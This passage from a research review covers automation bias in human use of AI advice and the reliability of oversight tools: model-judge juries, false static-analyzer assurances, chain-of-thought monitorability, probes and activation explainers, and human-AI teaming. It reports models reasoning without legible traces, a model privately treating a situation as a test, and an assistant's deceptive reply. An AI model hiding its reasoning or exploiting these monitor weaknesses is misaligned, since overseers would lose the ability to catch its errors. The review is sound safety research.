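| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Only the second experiment measured confidence. Without payment, participants' average confidence in their answers was 29.6 out of 100 when they had no AI and 75.9 when they had it.

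Payment made participants more careful. In the second and third experiments, paid participants asked for advice on about 0.5 to 0.75 fewer of the six questions on average, and those with access to AI got more answers right. The researchers had predicted that payment would make people decline more often, but that AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments showed any sign of this weakening. Payment raised the rate of declining by similar amounts with and without AI, though some of the increases were not statistically significant.

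Most of the problem remained even with the incentives. A paid participant could have declined all six questions and lost nothing. Based on the averages in the third experiment, a paid participant would have lost about 3 cents without AI and about 36 cents with it.

The study's design partly explains the drop in accuracy, since anyone who followed the advice would almost always be wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't reflect sensible reliance on a good tool, because the tool was bad, but the participants had no obvious way to know that. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on film trivia might reasonably expect this one to answer a question about a turtle correctly, and the researchers found that newer models often answered most of the six questions correctly. If the advice had usually been right, a drop in "I don't know" answers might have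 been an improvement. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test this.

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, which is a better sign of harm. Some of them must have given up an answer they knew or could have guessed. In the unpaid part of the third experiment, about 41 percent of the answers people gave without AI were correct, compared with 11 percent of those given with it.

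### Explanations or probabilities?

If people rely too much on an AI's answer, the interface could give them more information to judge it by, such as a written explanation or the model's estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *The Persuasion Paradox*, using visual puzzles with one panel missing from a three-by-three grid of shapes, and logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They chose the items so that the AI was right on six out of ten. Twenty university students per task used each form of support, and they earned money for correct answers.

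| Task and support | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, with explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, with explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT, AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |

The first version of the paper concluded from the puzzles that explanations substantially reduce people's ability to correct the AI's errors. But a later version, titled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, acknowledges that the difference between 16.2 and 37.5 percent was not statistically significant (p = 0.055), and concludes that no single form of support was best for both tasks. On the LSAT questions, the written explanations led to the most corrected errors and the highest accuracy.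 The paper reports the same test statistic for both of these measures, which is probably a mistake, so the statistical significance of that result is less certain than it appears.

The probabilities may have been less useful on the LSAT because the model often gave wrong answers a very high probability. On the puzzles, it more often spread its probability over several options, which would have warned participants to be careful.

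Even if the difference on the puzzles is real, probabilities would not always be the better choice. If the AI is right with probability a, then

> overall accuracy = a × (right answers accepted) + (1 − a) × (wrong answers corrected)

At the rates in the table, the two forms of support would lead to equal accuracy when the AI is right about 72 percent of the time. With a more accurate AI, people who read explanations would do better overall, because they accept more of its right answers, but they would still catch fewer of its errors. An organization that cares mainly about rare, serious errors might prefer a different interface from one that cares about average accuracy. This comparison assumes people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI, though they might well trust it more.

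Other research on explanations is also mixed. A review of 45 studies, described in Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust, including in incorrect recommendations. But in an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants' average confidence in their decisions was about the same, 5.70 to 5.78 on a seven-point scale, whether they read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. Their self-reported reliance on the AI didn't differ significantly either.

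### When people don't follow the machine

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that many studies of AI assistance report automation bias, while others report little or none. Results for experts differ even among studies where the system makes one recommendation that the user can accept or reject. Experts can often decide from the raw data, so they need the AI's explanation less.

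In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI's help. The help turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one in 477 of these, about 9 percent, and improvements outnumbered losses. But the AI was wrong in only 120 cases, or 2.3 percent, compared with 30 percent of the later suggestions in the mammogram study, so the overall result mostly reflects how pathologists respond to good advice. They could still have been strongly biased by the AI in the few cases where it was wrong.

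People also ignore good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial with 50 physicians, found that access to a language model didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used only conventional resources, so the physicians who had the model apparently made little use of what it could offer. Likewise, the students who saw only the AI's answers to the LSAT questions rejected more than a third of the correct ones. They got 48.5 percent of the questions right, and would have gotten 60 percent by accepting every answer.

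Results like these fit older research on advice from other people. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate toward an adviser's, although averaging the two would be more accurate. The same group can also rely too much on wrong advice and too little on right advice. The students who read explanations with the puzzles rejected about one in six of the AI's right answers and corrected only about one in six of its wrong ones.

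More recent evidence suggests that doctors can benefit from AI. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarizes several trials, cites a 2026 trial in which AI improved diagnosis as both a first and a second opinion, compared with conventional resources. But the doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

### Is it the fluency, the label or the effort saved?

*Augmentation or erosion?* raises the possibility that a model's fluent, assured prose could make automation bias worse, but reports that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

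Fluency can't fully explain why people rely on wrong machine advice, because they followed it from flight aids that displayed short messages and from a supposed mammogram reader that gave only a category. The film experiments didn't depend on long, persuasive answers either, since the researchers had told the model to answer briefly.

In a separate experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students first solved each visual puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap marking the parts of the image that influenced the model's answer. Average accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after students saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same (48.8 percent) after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. When students had disagreed with the AI and it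 was wrong, they gave the right answer 33.7 percent of the time, both before and after the explanation. In this small group, explanations made students more confident without making them more likely to follow a wrong AI answer. The figures combine written explanations with heatmaps, so they don't isolate the effect of prose.

Saving effort probably matters more. Skitka suggested in an interview with Aviation Today that people take the route that requires the least thought, and that they also feel less responsible for a task they share with a computer. The effort explanation fits Lyell and Coiera's finding that the bias occurs when advice is hard to check. It also fits the film experiments, in which people took more care when mistakes cost them money. But a payment could also make people trust their own knowledge more, so those experiments don't measure the effect of effort alone.

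The AI label itself could increase reliance if people treat a computer as an authority. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to present the same wrong answers in polished and plain wording, attribute them to an AI or a person, and make them easy or hard to check. None of the studies above varied all three.

### What reduces the bias

Telling people about the bias helps somewhat. In a second flight experiment, Skitka gave 144 students one of three kinds of instruction. Students told that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges followed, on average, 3.84 of the six wrong directives. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, and those told that people tend to rely too much on such aids, and make omission and commission errors as a result, followed 2.59. Only the improvement from learning about the bias was statistically significant. No form of instruction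 reduced omission errors.

Two other precautions in the same experiment, adding the word "Verify" to every directive and having a second person watch the screen, had no effect. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, reports that making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias in another flight simulation. Goddard and colleagues list design changes that can help, such as moving the advice to a different position on the screen, updating the confidence level shown with it, and providing information instead of a recommendation.

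Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's, so that a disagreement gives them a reason to check. The 27 students in the puzzle experiment worked this way. When the AI disagreed with them, the least confident switched to its answer 81.8 percent of the time, and the most confident did so 35.9 percent of the time. Sticking to a confident first answer helps when the AI is wrong but hurts when the AI is right. No group saw the AI's answer first, so the experiment can't show whether answering first reduced errors. In the 2026 medical trial that *AI Consilium* describes, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors made their own judgment before or after seeing its answer, so judging first wasn't necessary for a benefit.

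It is also impractical for reviewers to form their own judgment first when the task is long. A reviewer can estimate an orchard's harvest before reading a model's answer, but can't spend six days doing a research project before reading an agent's paper about it.

Cohen and colleagues examined a rule for reserving human judgment for the cases that need it most. It accepts the AI's answer if the AI's top option is far more probable than the next one, and otherwise uses the person's answer. On the visual puzzles, this would have given 69.5 percent accuracy, higher than any group of participants achieved. But they applied the rule to answers they had already collected, and the rule wouldn't catch errors that the AI makes with high confidence.

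### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, addresses automation bias by name. It covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, and can interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. Organizations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, by up to 16 months for uses such as hiring.

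The US Food and Drug Administration recognized the risk of automation bias in its nonbinding 2022 guidance on clinical decision-support software. A briefing from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that keeping a human in the loop works only if that person reviews effectively and consistently, which is not always the case.

The evidence above suggests that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. The physicians in Pakistan were still susceptible to wrong suggestions after training, and training did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's experiment. Being free to disregard an answer also helps little when people see no reason to doubt it.

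The AI Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Adding a second person made no difference in Skitka's experiment, but that person shared a screen with the first and also had to solve multiplication problems. Two people who check the evidence independently may do better, unless the system's suggestion misleads both of them.

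## How well automated monitors detect faulty reasoning

People can't read everything that models write, so developers use other models to read much of it. AISI says these monitors may need to detect mistakes, among other things, but warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. Honest mistakes should be easier to catch than sabotage because the model isn't trying to hide anything, but the monitor still has to tell sound reasoning from unsound reasoning when the two read alike.

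### How a model judges another model's work

A model judge is a language model given a piece of work and instructions for assessing it. For the orchard problem, the judge could be given the problem and one of the two answers, and told to reply "correct" or "incorrect". Some developers also give the judge the reasoning trace or a reference answer, such as 6,000. The judge can return a label, a score or a list of faults, and a program can combine several judges' labels into one verdict.

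Researchers test a judge by comparing its labels with those of human experts. The baseline is usually the score for giving every item the most common label. Many researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

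A perfect score doesn't always show that a monitor can detect faulty reasoning. In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-14B multiple-choice questions with a remark that a Stanford professor favored a wrong option. GPT-5.4 had to identify which of 22 answers the remark had changed, using the question, the reasoning trace, the answer and the answer key. It got all 22 right, when guessing would have gotten about half. But the changed answers were also the only wrong ones, so a program that only compared answers with the key would have done just as well, and the experiment doesn't show that reading the trace helped.

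### A jury that had the right answer

Li and colleagues also tested whether model judges could recognize bad security analysis. Three open models (DeepSeek-14B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-70B) examined pieces of code and reported whether each had a vulnerability, what type it was and whether an attacker could exploit it.

The jury consisted of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4.1. Each juror received the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, and judged existence, type and exploitability separately. A program took the majority view on each point and combined the results into one label of correct, partially correct or incorrect. A member of the research team who knew security analysis labeled the same work without seeing the jury's verdicts.

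The researchers used 30 tasks to tune the jury's prompt and 59 others for the test. Without the cases the human couldn't decide, the three models had produced 171 analyses. Adding up the results for all three gives this table:

| Human label | Jury: incorrect | Jury: partially correct | Jury: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 4 | 27 | 3 | 34 |
| Partially correct | 3 | 25 | 7 | 35 |
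| Correct | 18 | 26 | 58 | 102 |

The jury rejected only 4 of the 34 analyses that the human had labeled incorrect. It gave 27 of them partial credit and accepted 3. Its rejections were also unreliable, since the human had labeled 18 of the 25 rejected analyses correct. The jury matched the human label 51 percent of the time, while labeling every analysis correct would have matched it 60 percent of the time. The jury fell below that baseline for each of the three models.

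For DeepSeek-14B, the jury matched 42 percent of the human labels, compared with about 31 percent expected by chance. This gives a kappa of (0.42 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or about 0.16. A second human expert with the same materials as the jury reached a kappa of 0.56 with the first, so the materials contained enough information for people to agree moderately well.

One of the three accepted errors was in DeepSeek-14B's reasoning about C code that copies text. In C, a null character (a byte with the value zero) marks the end of a piece of text. The code measured a text's length n with the function strlen, set aside 2n + 1 bytes, and used the functions strcpy and strcat to write the text there twice. DeepSeek-14B's reasoning was that a null character in the middle of the text would make strlen return too small a number, so the copies would overflow the space.

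strlen, strcpy and strcat all stop at the first null character. Suppose the input is A, B, C, null, D, E, F. strlen returns 3, so the program sets aside 7 bytes. Then strcpy writes ABC and a null, and strcat replaces that null with another ABC and a new null. The result takes up exactly 7 bytes, and neither function copies D, E or F. (A text so long that computing 2n + 1 overflowed could still cause trouble, but that is a different fault.) All three jurors accepted the argument, which was coherent and began with the true fact that strlen stops at the first null, but both human experts rejected it.

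The jury would work better as an alarm than the 4-in-34 figure suggests. If a person rechecked everything that the jury didn't label fully correct, they would see 59 of the 69 flawed or partly flawed analyses, along with 44 of the 102 sound ones. On this simpler question of whether an analysis was fully correct, the jury scored above the baseline for all three models, though not significantly. A stricter rubric, which required quotations from the code as evidence for each condition, didn't solve the problem, because the jury then labeled almost nothing correct.

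The sample is small, and the three models answered the same 59 tasks, so the 34 failures aren't independent. The researchers also deliberately oversampled cases the monitor got wrong, which could explain some of the shortfall against the baseline. A jury with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better on the simpler question, with 71 percent accuracy against a baseline of 53 percent for DeepSeek-14B. But it didn't beat the baseline on the three-way labels, and Google's model returned usable votes on only about a quarter of those cases. Li and colleagues expect newer models, such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, to make better monitors.

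### Voting or pooling?

A majority vote among monitors improves fault detection only if each monitor catches more than half of the faults. Suppose 10 of 100 analyses are faulty, and each of three monitors independently catches 40 percent of the faulty analyses and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones.

| Rule | Faults caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| One juror decides | 4.0 | 9.0 |
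| Majority vote | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Any juror's alarm counts | 7.8 | 24.4 |

Voting would cut false alarms by almost three quarters but catch fewer faults than a single juror. Counting an alarm from any juror would catch nearly twice as many faults as a single juror, but most of the alarms would be false.

Pooling alarms worked well for Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten open-access psychology papers by changing some statements and deleting others, then had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and two commercial tools review the papers. Another model checked whether the reviewers' comments matched the planted errors. These are some of the results:

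| System | Errors caught | Comments made | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

GPT-5.5 caught more than two thirds of the errors for 30 cents a paper. The general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding the commercial tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times didn't find more errors, so the gain came from using different systems. Litvak also cites a similar University of Chicago study in which the best setup found 71.6 percent of errors planted in papers from eight subject areas.

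All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statements about preregistration (publishing the research plan in advance) and the assurance that the paper reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only those that worked, but no system flagged the omissions. Omissions were also the errors people missed most often in the study of moral explanations described earlier.

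Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, most of which didn't match a planted error. Some of those unmatched comments may have identified real flaws in the original papers, and others may have been wrong. The 11 systems in Litvak's ranking made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, so pooling them would leave a lot to sort through, even if many were duplicates.

The 71 catches also don't measure how many natural errors a model would find. The models caught nearly all of the errors in Litvak's first set, and Litvak replaced it with a harder one, so the test's difficulty was partly a choice. Litvak also spot-checked the 100 planted errors instead of verifying each one by hand.

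### False reassurance

A monitor may also fail to notice that something is missing because its materials list it as present. Liu and Gao (2026) studied this in *Trusting the Tool*, using models that looked for vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Alongside each function, the models received notes from a static analyzer, a program that examines code without running it. The researchers used pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, and falsified some of the notes. They reported a safety check as present in a vulnerable function that lacked it (a false assurance) or as missing from a repaired function that contained it (a false alarm).

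The models could refute the false notes by reading the code. One false assurance, for example, was that line 12 checked whether a number was negative, when that line only returned −1.

In one comparison, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75 percent of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but only 64 percent when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised the share of repaired functions that it correctly judged safe from 67 to 79 percent, because the model responded by looking for the check and often found it.

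Liu and Gao measured the difference with the formula

> A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

The first bracket uses vulnerable functions and the second uses repaired ones. A is positive if false assurances pull verdicts toward their claim more than false alarms do. In a follow-up on seven newer models, it averaged 0.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24. False assurances significantly lowered the detection of vulnerabilities in four of the seven, by 13 to 19 points, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. (Some models flagged nearly every function, so notes of either kind hardly changed their verdicts.)

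The models could often have spotted the false assurances. During the audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80 percent of false alarms but only 28 percent of false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79 percent of the false claims in the alarms and 76 percent of those in the assurances. It was still less likely to refute all the false claims about a function when they were assurances, so showing that a check is absent may be somewhat harder than finding one that exists.

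Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points in the first test, but the gain on new functions was only about 8 points and wasn't statistically significant. A separate verification step worked better. In one request the model checked every note against the code, and in the next it was shown which notes the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54 to 66 percent. Qwen-plus improved from 78 to 84 percent, which could have been chance.

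Reasoning traces often contain their own assurances, such as "I have confirmed that this covers every case." Liu and Gao tested notes from a tool, so their results may not apply to these assurances. But a monitor that accepts such an assurance would skip the most important check, which is whether the assurance is true.

### Does the trace contain enough to check?

A reader can find a bad step in a trace only if the model wrote it down. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a model grade traces on legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. After confirming that the grader responded to traces they had deliberately degraded, they applied it to several leading models on hard problems, and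 the traces scored high on both.

This is encouraging for detecting honest mistakes, since a monitor of those models would usually have had the relevant steps to read. It doesn't show that the monitor would have noticed which steps were wrong. The faulty orchard answer should score high on both scales, because anyone could follow its steps and arrive at 7,200.

Newer models may write down less of the reasoning a monitor needs. OpenAI studied two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model can reason without a written trace, and how much it can control what the trace contains. The first matters more for unintentional mistakes. Models got better at reasoning without a trace as the underlying model's perplexity fell, and with some changes in architecture. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become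 more intelligent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assesses monitorability with and without adversarial conditions. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's traces are less monitorable than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

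A model that solved the orchard problem without written steps might write only "7,200 kilograms". The monitor would have no steps to check and would have to solve the problem itself. It could often do so, because problems that a model can solve without written steps are probably easy for another model of similar ability. This would be harder in long projects, where one unwritten decision can affect days of later work.

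### Monitors that read internal activity

Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity directly, which Lindsey calls white-box monitoring. This could help detect mistakes, because a model's internal activity sometimes reflects a contradiction that doesn't appear in its answer.

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 25 pairs of short stories. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger in both stories, but she has never worried about her diet in the coherent one and has been a strict vegetarian for ten years in the incoherent one. The researchers trained probes to distinguish coherent from incoherent stories using a model's internal activity at the end of either the sentence with the contradiction or the whole story. They also asked the models to judge the stories' coherence. Guessing would be right about half the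 time on each measure.

| Model | Probe at the contradiction | Probe at the end of the story | Model's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 67% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94% | 82% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 68% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96% | 82% | 71% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 85% | 60% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 63% | 74% |

On a seven-point scale, four of the six models rated coherent and incoherent stories less than a point apart on average. Llama-3.1-70B separated them best, averaging 6.47 for coherent stories and 4.61 for incoherent ones. Two models wrote out their reasoning, but this didn't make them separate the stories well, and it sometimes led them to invent problems. Qwen3-8B, for instance, flagged as odd that a character exercised before and after his walks.

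The researchers gave the probes the location of the contradiction. A real monitor would have to search the whole text, and by the end of the story much of the signal had faded. The probes may also have detected surprise more than incoherence. When the researchers added a passage explaining that a friend had confused Mary with somebody else, the cheeseburger no longer contradicted anything, but the probes distinguished these explained stories from the incoherent ones only 41 to 64 percent of the time.

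It is also unclear how low the ratings should have been, because a story with one contradiction may be coherent in most other ways, and De Langis and colleagues compared the models with human reading times rather than human ratings. Still, someone who used one of these models to screen stories for contradictions would have missed many.

Internal activity isn't always more informative than the text. In the security study, Li and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a trace contained certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes did well, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.98, but simple classifiers that used only the words of the trace did about as well. Neither the probes nor the classifiers had to judge whether a step was correct. The classifiers described earlier, which used internal activity to detect errors a model repeated on every run, provide better evidence about honest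 mistakes.

A probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more flexible tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The tool has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of numbers representing the model's internal state into a description in ordinary language. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate, which encourages the first part to put useful information into its description.

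The researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. AI agents with the tool also did better than the comparison methods on a benchmark for investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, and a fluent description of internal activity can be wrong, just as a fluent trace can. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. They found that the descriptions became more informative during training, but these results don't show how often the tool would expose an honest reasoning error.

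An improved version of the Jacobian lens, described by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, could be more directly useful for that purpose. The Jacobian lens is a method of reading which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The improved version groups similar patterns of internal activity, fits a separate reading to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In tests, it found the intermediate quantities a model uses in its reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. Ayonrinde and Lindsey present this as a preliminary result.

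In the orchard problem, such a tool might show that the model represented 200 surviving trees just before it wrote 240. A monitor could then flag the mismatch. But if the model's internal activity also failed to account for the storm, both the activity and the text would indicate 240, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

Anthropic already builds monitors for its working systems on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In the December update, Lindsey judges that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The team is developing them mainly to detect misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words, so success at this wouldn't show that they can catch an honest mistake in a calculation.

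## Assistance, tests and formal proof as checks

A model that reviews another model's work can pass its comments to a person, who then decides. Together they should catch more faults than either would alone, provided that they make different mistakes and the person keeps noticing what the model misses.

### What AI help does to human corrections

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some questions asked whether an assistant's message was deceptive or whether an agent had behaved suspiciously. Others asked whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or which statements about a culture were true. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on an online platform. Each question received three answers without help and three with each of two kinds of help. In each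 condition, the most common of the three answers counted as the group's answer.

In the first kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers with a short rationale for each. The answers were shown in random order, without the model's confidence, so that people would not simply take the first. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, completed those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

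Working alone, people got 62.5 percent of the questions right and Sonnet got 65.3 percent. On 12.7 percent of the questions, about 500, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong. Shi and colleagues call this share the opportunity, because taking the human answer there would correct an error. The opposite case, in which Sonnet was right and the people were wrong, made up 15.5 percent. A perfect chooser, which took the right answer whenever either side had it, would score

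> model accuracy + opportunity = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

Help from the models shrank the opportunity.

| | No help | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Assistance barely changed people's overall accuracy, but they corrected far fewer of the models' errors. Of the roughly 1,370 questions Sonnet got wrong, people answered about 500 correctly without help and about 280 with its candidate answers. Gains on the questions the models got right offset this loss in the overall figure. Human accuracy on those questions rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 points with subtasks.

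Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 percent of the time. In one of these questions, a user asked which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend", and the assistant chose "statistically less likely", which assumes the user is male. When asked about the user's gender, the assistant then replied that it had no information. All three people without help correctly called this second message deceptive. Sonnet's top candidate was that the message was truthful, and two of the three people who saw the candidates agreed.

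The subtasks gave people little to do. Gemini filled in 96 percent of the subtasks for the culture questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

These comparisons between conditions don't prove that the help caused the drop. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. The models that gave the help also differed somewhat from the ones whose errors the researchers counted. On two of the datasets, only the latter could search the web, which may explain why accuracy was 26.3 points lower with candidate answers on a set of fact-finding questions. Still, automation bias would produce a drop on exactly the questions the model gets wrong, as happened here.

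The researchers also chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70 percent, to leave room for people to contribute. People can probably contribute less on ordinary tasks, where models are right more often.

### Why another model is a poor substitute

People were useful partners because their mistakes were less similar to the models' mistakes than the two models' mistakes were to each other. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors. Always picking the better of the two models' answers would have scored 74.9 percent on the test questions. Always picking the better of one model's answer and a person's would have scored 78.1 to 79.1 percent, even though the people were less accurate than either model.

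Other research also finds that models make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models forecasting 568 questions, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, use the same base architecture or are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of the trend.

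None of this establishes the cause, but one plausible explanation is that models learn from much of the same text by similar methods. People also learn from experience, and most have used a kitchen. That may help explain why, on one group of household tasks, they correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted.

To benefit from these differences, a system has to choose between the human answer and the model's without knowing which is right. Shi and colleagues tested such routing in 260 configurations, varying the dataset, the confidence signal and the pairing of people with models. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each configuration after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

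Routing helps when it takes the human answer in the 12.7 percent of cases where only the people were right, and hurts when it does so in the 15.5 percent where only the model was right, so it needs a signal that separates the two. The available signals were weak. Sonnet's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, and agreement among the three people separated theirs with an AUROC of 0.64. Checking whether a model's samples agree also fails when the model repeats the same error on every run. On 39 unsafe household tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five samples, so a rule based on agreement between samples kept that answer.

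### Critics and debate

An AI critic lists possible flaws in a piece of work for a person to consider. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which people found about 50 percent more flaws in summaries when they saw a model's critiques. In *ExCritique* (2026), an interactive tool for critiquing AI-written explanations helped people find more faulty explanations than a simpler tool did. But Shi and colleagues point out that people working with CriticGPT, a well-known critic model, did better than people without it but no better than the model alone.

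Critics can also judge by the wrong features. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested leading models on pairs of research proposals that differed by one planted flaw in the experimental design. The models missed many flaws, and the order of the proposals affected their choices. They favored specific detail and conventional practice even when those features contained the flaw.

Whether people can use such help depends partly on what they already believe. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that a model was right most of the time but not always, then asked them two-option questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. In the first study, 192 people questioned the model in a chat and were 71 percent accurate, while the model's initial answers were 75 percent accurate. Half of the people first read the model's arguments for both options. They were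 not significantly more or less accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the model had gotten wrong.

In the second study, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of model-written questions they could look into. Participants scored 73 percent with the list and 74 percent without it, and ten people who researched the questions without AI scored about the same. Accepting every answer from the model would have scored 75 percent. After their research, people were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Offering one group a $15 bonus for each right answer didn't prevent this.

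In a debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers before a judge, in the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false belief about their topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Questioning a single adviser assigned to argue for one answer left accuracy at about 50 percent.

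This result is encouraging but modest. Each question had two options, so 57.6 percent is not far above guessing, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. With about 100 people in each condition, the 9-point gap between the two final scores could be due to chance. Combining several people's judgements after the debate in a vote weighted by confidence helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the question after the debate added nothing.

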